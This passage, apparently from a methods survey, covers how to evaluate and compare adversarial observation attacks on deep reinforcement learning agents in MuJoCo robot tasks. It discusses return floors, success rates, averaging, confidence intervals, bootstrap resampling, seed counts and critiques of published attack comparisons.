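The choice of floor can also change which attack wins. In the example above, A wins when both floors are 0. Suppose instead that the robot on task 1 can run backwards and the tester sets that task's floor at −1,000, leaving the floor on task 2 at 0. A's mean scaled drop is then 67.5% and B's is 68.75%, so B wins.

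The floor should not depend on the attacks under test. If it were the lowest return that any attack in the comparison reached, adding an attack could change how the others rank. With only A and B, the floors would be 600 on task 1 and 0 on task 2, and A would win by 87.5% to 81.25%. Adding a third attack that lowered the task 1 return, and therefore the floor, to −1,000 but did little on task 2 would make B the winner.

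Another option is the return of the same robot with its motors switched off. This is very easy to measure, and a scaled drop above 1 means that the attacked victim does worse than the idle robot. But the scaled drop still has no upper limit, so one task can dominate the average.

When results are pooled across tasks, a better floor is the return of a controller trained to earn as little reward as possible while setting the torques directly. Because an observation attack acts only through the victim's torques, no such attack on any victim can produce a lower return than the best such controller. Training may not find the best one, so the tester should train several controllers and use the lowest return. This takes a few extra training runs per task, but the same floor then works for every victim and attack.

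A very low floor shrinks the percentage drops and the gaps between them. If the Ant floor were −3,000, PA-AD's drop would go from 145% to 95% and SA-RL's from 115% to 76%, narrowing the gap from about 30 points to about 20. The tester should set the floors before running any attack and publish them with the returns, so that readers can try other values.

### Drops on different victims

Drops in return are also hard to compare between agents with different clean returns. On HalfCheetah, PA-AD lowers the SA-PPO agent's return from 3,632 to 2,512, a drop of 31%. It lowers the PA-ATLA agent's return from 6,289 to 3,840, a drop of 39%. SA-PPO loses less in both points and percentage, but PA-ATLA still earns 1,328 more points under attack. Someone choosing one of these agents to deploy would probably prefer PA-ATLA.

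Percentages don't make attacks tested on different victims comparable either, because they correct only for the size of the clean return, not for how fragile each victim is.

### One number for a range of budgets

A curve of attacked return against the perturbation budget contains more information than the return at a single budget, but researchers often want one number. The area under the curve, divided by the width of the budget range, is the average attacked return over all budgets up to ε_max. A lower average means a stronger attack. Testers can estimate the area from a few budgets by joining the measured points with straight lines.

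The section on budgets gave invented curves for a gradient attack, which was stronger at small budgets, and a learned attack, which was stronger at ε = 0.10. Summarising those curves in different ways gives different winners:

| Summary | Gradient attack | Learned attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area up to ε = 0.10 | 2,650 | 2,763 | Gradient |
| Area up to ε = 0.20 | 1,938 | 1,831 | Learned |
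| Plain mean of the four tested budgets | 2,038 | 2,100 | Gradient |

The plain mean weights the four tested budgets equally, while the area gives more weight to budgets with wide gaps around them. The two differ here because three of the four budgets lie in the lower half of the range.

An area can also hide a collapse. Oikarinen and colleagues attacked HalfCheetah agents with MAD at three budgets:

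| Agent | No attack | ε = 0.0375 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.15 | Average from the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 | 4,388 |
| SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 | 4,174 |

At 0.15, the customary budget for HalfCheetah, the undefended agent's return is barely a third of SA-PPO's. Yet it looks slightly more robust by area under the curve, because its high returns at small budgets outweigh the collapse at the end of the range. Those high returns come mostly from its higher clean return. Testers can report the area as a summary alongside the curve if they chose the range of budgets in advance, but it can't replace the curve.

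### Success rates

A success rate counts the episodes in which the victim's return falls below a threshold τ. It is easy to understand, but it discards the size of the loss, and the choice of τ can decide whether two attacks look equally strong. On the undefended Hopper, the mean return is 636 under SA-RL (standard deviation 9) and 160 under PA-AD (standard deviation 136). If success means falling below 25% of the clean return (792), both attacks succeed in practically every episode. If it means falling below 10% (317), SA-RL almost never succeeds, while PA-AD succeeds in about 87% of episodes if its returns are roughly normally distributed.

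Success rates make more sense when the harm is a specific event. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, argue that cumulative reward is too generic to capture complex safety requirements. They give the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attack that minimises return steers the robot away from the coins, but may never steer it into the bomb. RAT instead aims for a behaviour that people choose:

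1. People compare pairs of short recordings and pick the one closer to the behaviour they want.
2. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning uses it to train an "intention policy" that shows the behaviour.
3. The attacker learns to alter the victim's observations so that the victim's actions resemble those of the intention policy, with more weight on states that matter more to the attack's success.

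A victim under such an attack could perform the chosen behaviour and still earn a high return. Ranking RAT and SA-RL by attacked return would favour SA-RL, and ranking them by how often the chosen behaviour occurs would favour RAT, because each attack trains on the measure that favours it. A paper that compares the two should state which kind of harm its claim is about, and it can report both measures for both attacks.

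### Averages over attacks

Papers about defences often test a victim with several attacks and report the average. Sun and colleagues do this, and they highlight the agent with the highest average return as the most robust. Their SA-PPO agent for Ant has a clean return of 4,292 and an average of 2,855 over five attacks, which suggests a loss of about a third. The individual results look very different:

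| | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO on Ant | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 | 2,855 | −1,296 |

An attacker who can run all five attacks would choose PA-AD and leave the agent with a negative return. Random noise and MAD raise the average, but an attacker would have no reason to use either because the agent's return under them is higher than its clean return. Adding five more attacks as weak as random noise would raise the average to about 3,920 without making the agent any safer. The lowest return in the list is an upper bound on the agent's worst-case return, and adding an attack can only lower that bound or leave it unchanged.

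The two summaries can also rank victims in opposite orders. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher average than the ATLA agent (3,259 vs. 3,178) but a lower worst result (1,042 vs. 1,224). Both gaps are small, and confidence intervals are needed to judge whether they exceed chance.

Testers can also use the worst result to measure what an attack adds to a set of attacks, by calculating how much the victim's lowest return would rise without that attack. On the SA-PPO Ant agent, leaving out PA-AD would raise the lowest return from −1,296 to 2,511, so PA-AD adds 3,807 points. Robust Sarsa adds nothing on this agent, although it is much stronger than random noise. On the PA-ATLA Hopper agent, PA-AD adds nothing and SA-RL adds 992 points. An attack with a mediocre average across victims can still be worth running if it exposes weaknesses in a few agents that every other attack misses.

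Testers should also average each attack's returns over episodes before taking the minimum across attacks. Suppose one attack leaves returns of 0 and 2,000 from two starting poses, and another leaves 2,000 and 0. Each attack has a mean of 1,000, so the minimum is 1,000. Taking the lower return from each pose first gives a mean of 0, which an attacker could reach only by recognising from the starting pose which attack would work. If the outcome depends on chance events later in the episode, no attacker could make that choice in advance, and 0 would be too pessimistic.

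### Changed actions and certified actions

Some papers report how often an attack changes the victim's action. Others report the action certification rate, the share of steps at which a mathematical bound guarantees that no allowed perturbation can change the action. Neither metric measures reward. Oikarinen and colleagues object that changing one early action can greatly change the rest of the episode and its result, so a high certification rate doesn't guarantee a high return.

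Their Atari results show how poorly certification rate can predict reward under attack. On Pong, at a budget of 1/255 of the pixel range, SA-DQN had a certification rate of 100% and one of their own agents had a rate of 75.5%. Both scored the maximum 21 points under a PGD attack at that budget. At five times the budget, SA-DQN scored −19.75, while the agent with the lower rate still scored 21. A consistently mediocre agent can also have a high certification rate. On Freeway, one version of their defence had a rate of 100% but scored only 21.75 with or without an attack, while another had a rate of 99.8% and scored about 33.

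Oikarinen and colleagues propose a measure based on reward instead. The quantity they want is the return under the worst possible sequence of perturbations, which is impractical to calculate exactly. They approximate it with the greedy worst-case reward:

1. At each step, calculate a lower and an upper bound on the score that the network could give each action under any allowed perturbation.
2. Keep every action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. The attacker might be able to make the victim choose any of these.
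3. Take the action on this list that the unperturbed network rates lowest.
4. Add the resulting reward to the total, and repeat until the episode ends.

Oikarinen and colleagues also define an absolute worst-case reward, computed by trying every sequence of listed actions. If the victim and the environment are deterministic, it is a guaranteed lower bound on the worst-case return, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. They could therefore check the greedy version against it only on the first 80 frames of Freeway. The two agreed on every episode at three of the five budgets and on 37 of 40 episodes at the other two. In the remaining three episodes, the greedy version overestimated the worst-case reward.

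The greedy version can be higher or lower than the true worst-case reward, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. It may be too high because it picks the action that looks worst at each step, and so can miss an action that looks good but leads to low reward later, as in the fork example. It may be too low because the bounds can include actions that no real perturbation could cause. At the same budget, an undefended Pong agent scored 21 under PGD, the best possible score, and −21 by the greedy measure, the worst possible. PGD may have missed a far more damaging attack, or the bounds may have been loose, as they often are for networks without robust training.

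Neither the certification rate nor the greedy measure carries over directly to MuJoCo, because torques are continuous. No action would count as certified, and there is no finite list of actions from which to pick the worst. Bounds on the victim's output could still be useful. If the victim always takes its mean action, the bounds give a range for each torque that contains every value an observation attack could cause. A tester could train an attacker that chooses torques directly within those ranges. The best such attacker would do at least as much damage as the best observation attack, so it would be encouraging if the victim still earned a high return against the trained attacker, although training may not find the best one.

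### A score that mixes damage with cost

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, automate the search for strong attacks on world-model agents, which learn to predict how their surroundings respond to their actions and use those predictions to make decisions. Their system starts from attack settings that worked on similar tasks, and a language model helps it to propose new ones. It scores each setting by a utility:

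U = D + 0.25 · F − 0.15 · log(1 + T) − 0.05 · V

- D is the reward lost, (J_0 − J) / (|J_0| + 1).
- F is the share of steps at which the attack changes the action. For continuous actions, this means a change larger than a small threshold.
- T is the time that the evaluation takes.
- V is the standard deviation of the attacked returns, divided by |J_0| + 1.

The utility was meant to guide a search with limited computing time, where penalizing slow settings is reasonable, but it is less suitable for deciding which attack is strongest. Once an evaluation takes more than a few seconds, doubling its running time lowers the utility by about 0.10, which offsets ten percentage points of lost reward. Running time depends partly on the tester's computer, which doesn't affect how robust the victim is.

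On a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to run, the search chose an attack that removed 64% of the reward and had a utility of 0.307. Another attack removed 93% but had a utility of 0.228. The second attack scored 0.28 higher on lost reward but 0.08 lower overall, so the first must have scored 0.36 higher on the other three terms combined. Changed actions can account for at most 0.25 of that difference, so running time or variability must account for the rest. On half of the 26 Atari games, the attack with the highest utility was also not the one that removed the most reward among the best settings found for each type of attack.

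The term for changed actions is also a poor predictor of how much reward an attack removes. On a task where a two-legged robot has to stand, the chosen attack changed 92% of actions but removed only 15% of the reward. On a task where a two-link pendulum has to be swung up, the chosen attack changed 33% of actions and removed 99% of the reward.

Guo and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reporting lost reward separately from utility, but one extreme game raises their Atari average. The mean of D over the 26 games is 1.034, higher than the value on 24 of them. D is 7.146 on Private Eye, meaning that the victim lost about seven times its clean score. Without that game, the mean is 0.79, close to the median of 0.81 for all 26 games. The main finding still holds, because WMAttack removed more reward than both rival search methods on 24 of the 26 games. But excluding Private Eye shrinks its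 lead in mean lost reward over the better rival, an adapted version of the Claudini search method, from 0.54 to 0.37.

A tester can use such a utility fairly by letting it guide the search and then ranking the best candidates by their return under attack on new episodes. The tester can report running time in a separate column.

### Falling, stalling and running backwards

Two attacks can leave the same return in very different ways. The task rules make it possible to separate them with two extra measurements: the number of steps the robot survived, T, and the net distance it moved forward, d, in metres. Speed is distance divided by the length of a step, so the speeds in an episode add up to d/0.008 = 125d on Hopper and Walker2d and to d/0.05 = 20d on HalfCheetah and Ant. The return is therefore

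- T + 125d − torque cost on Hopper and Walker2d
- 20d − torque cost on HalfCheetah
- T + 20d − torque cost − contact cost on Ant

These three invented Walker2d episodes all have a return of about 1,000, ignoring the small torque cost:

| What happened | Steps survived | Distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran at 3 m/s, then fell | 250 | 6 m | 250 + 750 |
| Slowed to 1 m/s, then fell | 500 | 4 m | 500 + 500 |
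| Stood still | 1,000 | 0 m | 1,000 + 0 |

Under these formulas, some published returns could have come from very different movements. On HalfCheetah, the torque penalty is between 0 and 600 per episode, so SA-RL's return of −660 means the robot finished 3 to 33 metres behind its starting point. This is consistent with the rollouts in which Zhang and colleagues saw it run backwards. With PA-AD's return of −356, the robot could have finished anywhere from 18 metres behind its starting point to 12 metres ahead of it. It may have run backwards, or it may have moved forwards slowly while incurring a large torque penalty.

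The range is even wider on Ant, where the torque cost can reach 4,000. If the episodes lasted the full 1,000 steps, PA-AD's return of −2,580 could come from a robot that ran about 180 metres backwards using little torque or from one that used full torque and moved about 20 metres forwards.

A tester should therefore log the steps survived, the distance travelled, the torque cost and the rule that ended each episode. For HalfCheetah, the tester should also log the torso's angle, because episodes continue even if the robot lands on its back. The tester can then report the share of episodes in which the robot fell, stalled or reversed, using thresholds chosen in advance. For example, a robot could count as stalled if it covers less than 10% of the distance it covers without an attack.

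These shares can also show that an attack did less damage than the task allows. A Walker2d agent that stands still would have lost more reward by falling early, and a HalfCheetah agent that lies still would have lost more by running backwards. The victim may be robust enough to prevent either outcome within the attack budget, but many stalled episodes give a tester a specific reason to keep searching for a stronger attack.

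## Deciding whether a difference between attacks is real

An attacked return is an estimate that would change if the test were repeated. New episodes would start from slightly different poses, and retraining the attacker or the victim would produce a different one. Papers usually report a mean and standard deviation over 50 episodes, which describes only the variation between episodes.

### A published gap of 54 points

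In 2021, Zhang and colleagues ran each attack for 50 episodes on their SA-PPO agent for Hopper. The agent's return was 1,076 ± 791 under SA-RL and 1,130 ± 42 under Robust Sarsa, so they marked SA-RL as the strongest attack.

The number after each ± is the standard deviation of single episodes. The uncertainty of an average is its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes. That gives 112 for SA-RL and 6 for Robust Sarsa. If the two sets of episodes are independent, the standard error of the gap is

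√(791²/50 + 42²/50) ≈ 112

The 54-point gap is about half its standard error. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 171 points in Robust Sarsa's favour to 279 in SA-RL's. The test therefore doesn't establish which attack is stronger on this agent. Detecting a true gap of 54 points with 80% probability would require about 1,700 episodes per attack.

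On the undefended Hopper, SA-RL's lead of 158 points over Robust Sarsa is almost five times its standard error of 34, so episode noise is a poor explanation for it. But the lead was measured on one trained network, and checkpoints from a single training run can differ by more than that. One Walker2d agent's return under Robust Sarsa was 1,744 after 40% of training and 739 after 60%, a difference of about 11 standard errors. Fifty episodes can measure one checkpoint quite precisely, but they don't show how other agents trained the same way would perform.

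Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that random seeds alone can produce a significant difference between groups of agents. They trained ten HalfCheetah agents with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, then split them into two groups of five and averaged each group's results. The averages differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

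### Episodes, attackers and victims

The three sources of variation are nested, because each attacker belongs to one victim and each episode to one attacker. Suppose a tester trains V victims, runs the attack's training K times on each, and tests every resulting attacker for E episodes. The variance of the overall average is

σ_victim²/V + σ_attacker²/(V·K) + σ_episode²/(V·K·E)

*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the same formula for training seeds, environments and trajectories. Attacking more agents shrinks all three terms, while running more episodes shrinks only the trajectory term.

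If a paper reports the strongest attacker from a search, the whole search counts as one run of the attack, since repeating the experiment would mean repeating the search. If repeating the search is impractical, a tester can split a population of 600 attackers at random into three groups of 200 and treat each group as a separate search.

The formula also applies to the gap between two attacks. In this invented example, the gap's standard deviation is 400 points between victims, 300 between searches on one victim, and 700 between episodes.

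| Victims | Searches per victim | Episodes per search | Total episodes | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 510 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 406 |
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 114 |

With one victim, running 20 times as many episodes reduces the standard error by only 2%. In the first row, a tester who counted only the variation between episodes would report a standard error of 99 instead of 510. Even with 20 victims, treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would give 27 instead of 114.

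The 2026 re-evaluation by Andam and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per attack but reported only one agent for each method and task. On the Hopper agent trained with RADIAL and the SA penalty, the three attacks left returns between 1,053.6 and 1,056.6, with standard deviations of 864 to 964. SA-RL had the lowest return, so it counts as the winner in a tally of the strongest attacks. If the published figures were ordinary means, its 3-point lead over Robust Sarsa would have a standard error of about 41, and detecting a true gap that small would take roughly 1.5 million episodes per attack. This result is better described as a tie.

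### When the robot either survives or collapses

A standard deviation of 791 around a mean of 1,076 suggests that the episodes did not all end similarly. If one episode in twelve returned about 3,700 points, as it would without an attack, and the others returned about 840, the mean and standard deviation would match the published ones. SA-RL would then do more damage than Robust Sarsa in about 11 of 12 episodes, even though the test can't distinguish their means. The individual returns would show whether this happened.

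When returns split like this, the choice of average matters. The median is the middle value, and the interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half. These are invented returns from eight Hopper episodes under each of three attacks:

| Attack | Returns | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,050, 1,080, 1,100, 1,120, 1,140, 1,160, 1,180, 1,210 | 1,130 | 1,130 | 1,130 |
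| Two survivals | 600, 620, 640, 650, 660, 680, 3,500, 3,600 | 1,369 | 655 | 658 |
| Three survivals | 600, 620, 640, 650, 660, 3,500, 3,550, 3,600 | 1,728 | 655 | 1,363 |

The steady attack is strongest by the mean, but the attack with two survivals is strongest by the IQM. The median is the same with two survivals as with three, but the IQM more than doubles because the third survival falls in the middle half of the scores.

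Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) made the IQM common in reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They recommend it because a few extreme scores can dominate a mean, while a median needs many more runs to detect the same improvement. But they take the ordinary mean of each run's episodes first, then the IQM across training runs. Andam and colleagues instead report the IQM of episode returns, which can hide a substantial share of surviving episodes. Their SA agent for Walker2d has a clean return of 6,129 and an IQM of 401 under SA-RL, with a standard deviation of 2,097. If the failed episodes all earned about 400 and the others about 6,100, roughly one episode in six survived, and the mean was about 1,300.

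Since "stronger" here means a lower expected return, a tester should take the mean over episodes and keep the interquartile mean (IQM) for summarising results across victims. Plotting the share of episodes above each return shows how the episodes split. Agarwal and colleagues recommend such plots, which they call performance profiles, for training runs. If one attack's curve is below another's at every return, it is the stronger attack by the mean, and no return threshold applied to both attacks would reverse the order.

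### Pairing the tests

Both attacks should face the same victims, so that an unusually fragile victim lowers both returns and largely cancels out of the gap. If σ_1 and σ_2 are the standard deviations across victims under each attack, and ρ is the correlation between the two returns, the variance of the gap is

σ_1² + σ_2² − 2ρσ_1σ_2

If scores under each attack have a standard deviation of 600 across victims and a correlation of 0.7 between attacks, a paired test, which runs both attacks on the same victims, gives score differences with a standard deviation of 465. With separate victims for each attack, the standard deviation would be 849, and matching the paired test's precision would take 3.3 times as many victims per attack.

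*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows how much pairing runs by seed can matter, using a simulated economy in which a program learns tax policy. With 22 shared seeds, adding a basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis paired the runs, and −0.097 to 0.018 when it treated them as independent.

Sharma also warns that pairing increases the variance if the correlation is negative. This could happen in a panel that mixes victims trained against SA-RL with victims trained against PA-AD, because a victim that resists one attack may be weak against the other. The tester should then analyse each kind of victim separately. Using different victims for each attack might also reduce the variance, but the tester could no longer see which attack is stronger against each victim.

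The tester should also give both attacks the same starting poses and simulator seeds, the numbers that fix the simulator's random draws. This usually helps less, because the robot's movements soon diverge under different attacks. If the victim, the attacker and the simulator are deterministic, repeating a seed repeats the episode and adds no information. The tester therefore needs many seeds that were not used to choose the attackers. Agarwal and colleagues caution that a fixed list of seeds may favour one method and doesn't show whether a result would hold with other seeds.

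### Resampling the victims first

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. For two attacks on one kind of victim, the full procedure is:

1. Train several victims independently, choosing them without looking at attack results.
2. Run each attack's search several times on every victim, and test the selected attackers on the same new starting poses and seeds.
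3. For each victim, subtract the mean return under attack A from the mean return under attack B. A positive gap means that A is stronger.
4. Draw V victims at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
5. Within each drawn victim, draw searches for each attack with replacement, and then draw episodes, keeping episodes with the same seed together.
6. Recalculate the average gap, and repeat steps 4 to 6 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

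Step 4 matters most, because each victim's gap already includes the random variation from its own attackers and episodes. Drawing attackers and episodes as well makes the interval somewhat wider, which is a safer error than making it too narrow.

The level at which the data are resampled can change the conclusion. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a paper on contrastive learning, averaging over seeds before resampling gave an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075 for one effect. Hierarchical resampling gave an interval from −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reports no effect.

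Bootstrapping cannot make up for having very few victims. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) resamples three training seeds, then test items, and warns that its intervals are only approximate. With three victims, 1 in 27 bootstrap samples (3.7%) contains only the victim with the lowest gap. Since only 2.5% of samples fall below the interval, its lower end depends on that one victim. When Agarwal and colleagues checked bootstrap intervals on 26 Atari games combined, the intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but good with ten. They consider the method less useful for a single task with few runs.

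An exact sign-flip test is a useful check on whether one attack is stronger than another. If neither is stronger and the gaps are symmetric around zero, each victim's gap could equally well have had the opposite sign. With V victims, the test tries all 2^V combinations of signs, and the p-value is the fraction whose average gap is at least as large as the observed one in either direction. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses this test with training seeds as the units, and notes that equal means alone don't justify the test. With five victims, the p-value is 0.06 even if the same attack wins on all five, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The lowest possible p-value is 0.03 with six victims and 0.002 with ten.

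The tester should also report the probability that A beats B on a new victim, estimated as the share of tested victims on which A leaves the lower return. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar measure, the probability of improvement, to compare training algorithms, and found that several claimed improvements on the Procgen games had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method. If A wins on 8 of 10 victims, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. The win rate also ignores the size of each win. If A won eight times by 20 points and lost twice by 2,000, it would still have an 80% win rate but do much worse than B on average, so a paper should report both the win rate and the average difference.

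### How many victims are enough

For a paired comparison, the approximate number of victims is

n = 7.85 · s² / Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest gap worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the gap across victims. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of Δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Halving Δ quadruples the number of victims needed. The formula assumes roughly normal averages and underestimates n by about two victims when n is small.

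Using the invented standard deviations from before (400 between victims, 300 between searches and 700 between episodes), it gives:

| Searches per victim | Episodes per search | s | Victims for Δ = 500 | Δ = 300 | Δ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 510 | 9 | 23 | 204 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 8 | 22 | 197 |
| 3 | 50 | 440 | 7 | 17 | 152 |

For a gap of 300, running three searches per victim instead of one cuts the number of victims needed from 23 to 17 but raises the number of searches per attack from 23 to 51. This is worthwhile only if training a victim takes much more computation than attacking it, which is unlikely with large attacker populations. Andam and colleagues spent 1,382 CPU-hours per agent. At that rate, attacking 23 victims to get a fairly firm answer for one kind of agent on one task would take almost as much computing time as their whole re-evaluation of 24 agents.

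The three teams' results for SA-RL and PA-AD on undefended agents give a rough estimate of s. On Hopper, PA-AD's lead over SA-RL was 476, −589 and −744 points, with a standard deviation of 664. With that s, detecting a true gap of 300 points would take about 39 agents. On Ant, PA-AD led by 1,708, 915 and 1,709 points, so three agents give reasonable evidence that it is stronger there. These figures also include differences in code and tuning between the teams, and a standard deviation from three values could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

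A pilot is a more reliable way to choose the number of seeds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running about ten seeds, calculating the standard deviation of the paired differences, and using it to set the final number. Smaller pilots are risky. In the safe-control benchmark *CRAX* (2026), the 95% interval's half-width averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and a few seeds could also make a task look more settled than it was. The pilot has to include different victims because variation within an evaluation can't determine the number of seeds, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out.

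The number of seeds needed also depends on the measure. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, compared agents with and without memory in a small grid world, and separately estimated the variation due to training seeds, maps and repeated evaluations. Detecting a 10-point difference in success rate took 11 paired seeds. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that had "acquired" the task, a yes-or-no verdict, took 93. Re-evaluation changed that verdict for 8 of 30 agents with memory. Classifying each attacked agent as "broken" or "not broken" may cause the same problem.

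### Many tasks, victims and budgets

A comparison on four tasks, six kinds of attacked agent and three budgets has 72 cells. If two attacks were equally strong everywhere, testing each cell at the 5% level would still produce a significant difference in 3.6 cells on average. An author who discussed only those cells could make either attack look better.

The best protection is to choose one main comparison, such as the average gap over all 72 cells, and its scale before seeing any results. The bootstrap should draw victims separately within each combination of task and kind of victim, so that every combination keeps its weight. It should also keep each victim's results at the three budgets together, because they are not independent.

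For a few further comparisons, such as one per task, Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. The tester sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, compares the lowest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200 for four tasks, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two tasks pass, but the third fails, though it would have passed without the correction. For larger sets of tests, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

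Testing every cell separately takes many victims. With 72 cells, Holm's first threshold is about 0.0007. With ten victims per cell, the smallest p-value the sign-flip test can give is about 0.002, so an attack that won on all ten victims in every cell would not be significant in any of them. Reaching significance would take 12 victims per cell, while the single main comparison could reach it with far fewer.

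Reveron-Fonseca also set a minimum effect size of 15 points before running the experiment. An agent with memory scored 3.3 points higher than an agent without memory that received the time step, with a corrected p-value of 0.041. Because the gap was smaller than 15 points, Reveron-Fonseca reported the claim as unsupported. The correction also counted a planned comparison that was never run, so dropping it did not make the threshold for significance easier to meet in the others. Someone testing attacks can likewise state in advance the smallest gap in return that would matter, and publish all 72 cells with their intervals, including those where the new attack lost.

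## Checking published comparisons and shared test suites

Most published comparisons of attacks fail at least one of the tests described so far, and readers usually have only the paper and its appendix to judge by. Seven questions find most of the problems:

| Item | Question |
|---|---|
| Access | Which attacks use the victim's weights, the simulator or the rewards? |
| Budget | Do all attacks have the same ε, norm and units, and does shared code enforce the limit? |
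| Timing | May every attack act at the same number of steps? |
| Victims | How many agents did the researchers attack, and were any of them defended? |
| Tuning | How many settings and seeds did the researchers try for each attack? |
| Metric | Can readers see the attacked returns, or only an average? |
| Uncertainty | Is the gap larger than the variation between episodes, attackers and victims? |

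Two papers that claim stronger attacks, one from 2021 and one from 2026, pass some of these checks and fail others.

### An attack that imitates a saboteur

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the attacker's problem into two stages:

1. Train a "deceptive policy" that controls the robot's motors directly and earns as little reward as possible. On HalfCheetah, such a policy would run backwards.
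2. At every step of the test, work out what the deceptive policy would do in the true state. Then use PGD to find the allowed false state that brings the victim's action distribution closest to it.

For PPO policies, the second stage reduces to minimising a weighted squared distance between two torque vectors, which is almost the same as PA-AD's target-action objective. PA-AD's targets come from a director that trains on the victim and learns which actions the budget can produce. The other attack takes its targets from a deceptive policy trained without the victim, so they may include torques that no allowed false state can cause.

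Qiaoben and colleagues call their approach "optimistic" because it assumes that the victim under attack will do about as badly as the deceptive policy. They call the critic-based attack and Robust Sarsa "pessimistic" because both value actions as if the attack had little effect on the victim's later behaviour. In the earlier fork example, the worst attack was missed because of that assumption. The two-stage attack would find the worst case of −40, because a deceptive policy would head for the bridge and then for the trap.

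Optimism can also mislead an attacker. Suppose the budget gave the attacker no influence over the victim on the bridge, where the victim's expected reward is 80. The two-stage attack would still send the victim there every time, which would raise its expected return from 52 to 80. An attack based on the victim's own value function would instead lower the expected return from 52 to 24.

The paper proves that the two-stage attack beats any given weaker attack if the victim can be made to copy the deceptive policy closely enough. The proof measures closeness by the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, which has no upper limit for two normal distributions with the same spread but different means. The condition therefore fails for a PPO victim unless the means match exactly, so the claim for MuJoCo depends on the experiments.

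### Which of the two-stage results hold up

The team attacked plain PPO agents on the four MuJoCo tasks, using the code and trained agents that Zhang and colleagues released with their 2021 paper. Every attack had an L∞ limit, and each average covers 50 episodes.

| Task | ε | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 | 3,290 | 2,808 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 4,491 | 1,299 | 880 | −30 |
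| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,102 | 339 | −658 | −315 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,861 | 413 | −493 | −841 |

The two-stage attack gives the lowest return on three of the four tasks. Qiaoben and colleagues don't say whether they copied the baseline results or reran the baselines. They appear to have rerun them, because the returns on several tasks are close to the 2021 returns but not identical, as would be expected from new episodes on the same agents.

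Some baseline attacks are much weaker when rerun than in the original results. In 2021, Robust Sarsa reduced the Hopper agent's return to about 794, but in the table above it reduces the return only to 2,808, barely below the 2,850 under random noise. The slightly smaller ε is unlikely to explain the 2,000-point difference. Robust Sarsa needs new settings for each victim, and the paper doesn't describe a search for them.

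The same problem undermines the result on Ant. Zhang and colleagues' SA-RL attacker had reduced the Ant agent's return to −872, slightly below the two-stage attack's −841. The two-stage average has a standard error of 70 points, so the two attacks should be treated as tied. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL is stronger by 343 points, about eight standard errors.

The Hopper result is much more convincing, although it comes from only one trained agent. The repeated SA-RL attack performed as well as the original (637 compared with 636), and the two-stage attack's lead of 525 points is 25 times its standard error.

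The largest lead is on Walker2d, but it was measured at ε = 0.15, three times the customary budget of 0.05. SA-RL's attacker would have been at a disadvantage if it had trained at 0.05, and the paper doesn't report its training budget. Random noise left the agent with 4,275 points at 0.15, while Zhang and colleagues reported 3,007 at 0.05. Three times as much noise should not do less harm to the same agent, and a gap of almost 1,300 points is unlikely to be chance. The agents, the noise or the actual budgets probably differed between the two papers.

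The return of −30 on Walker2d still shows that the attack made a walking robot move backwards. The survival bonus on this task outweighs the torque penalty, so the return can fall below zero only if the robot moves backwards. SA-RL's 880 points are not evidence of such a reversal. It is not known whether the attack could reverse the robot at ε = 0.05.

The attacks also differ in their access to the victim. The two-stage attack uses the victim's gradients, so Robust Sarsa is a closer match for it than SA-RL is. Against undefended PPO agents, the two-stage attack beats Robust Sarsa on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, even if the better results from 2021 replace the repeated ones.

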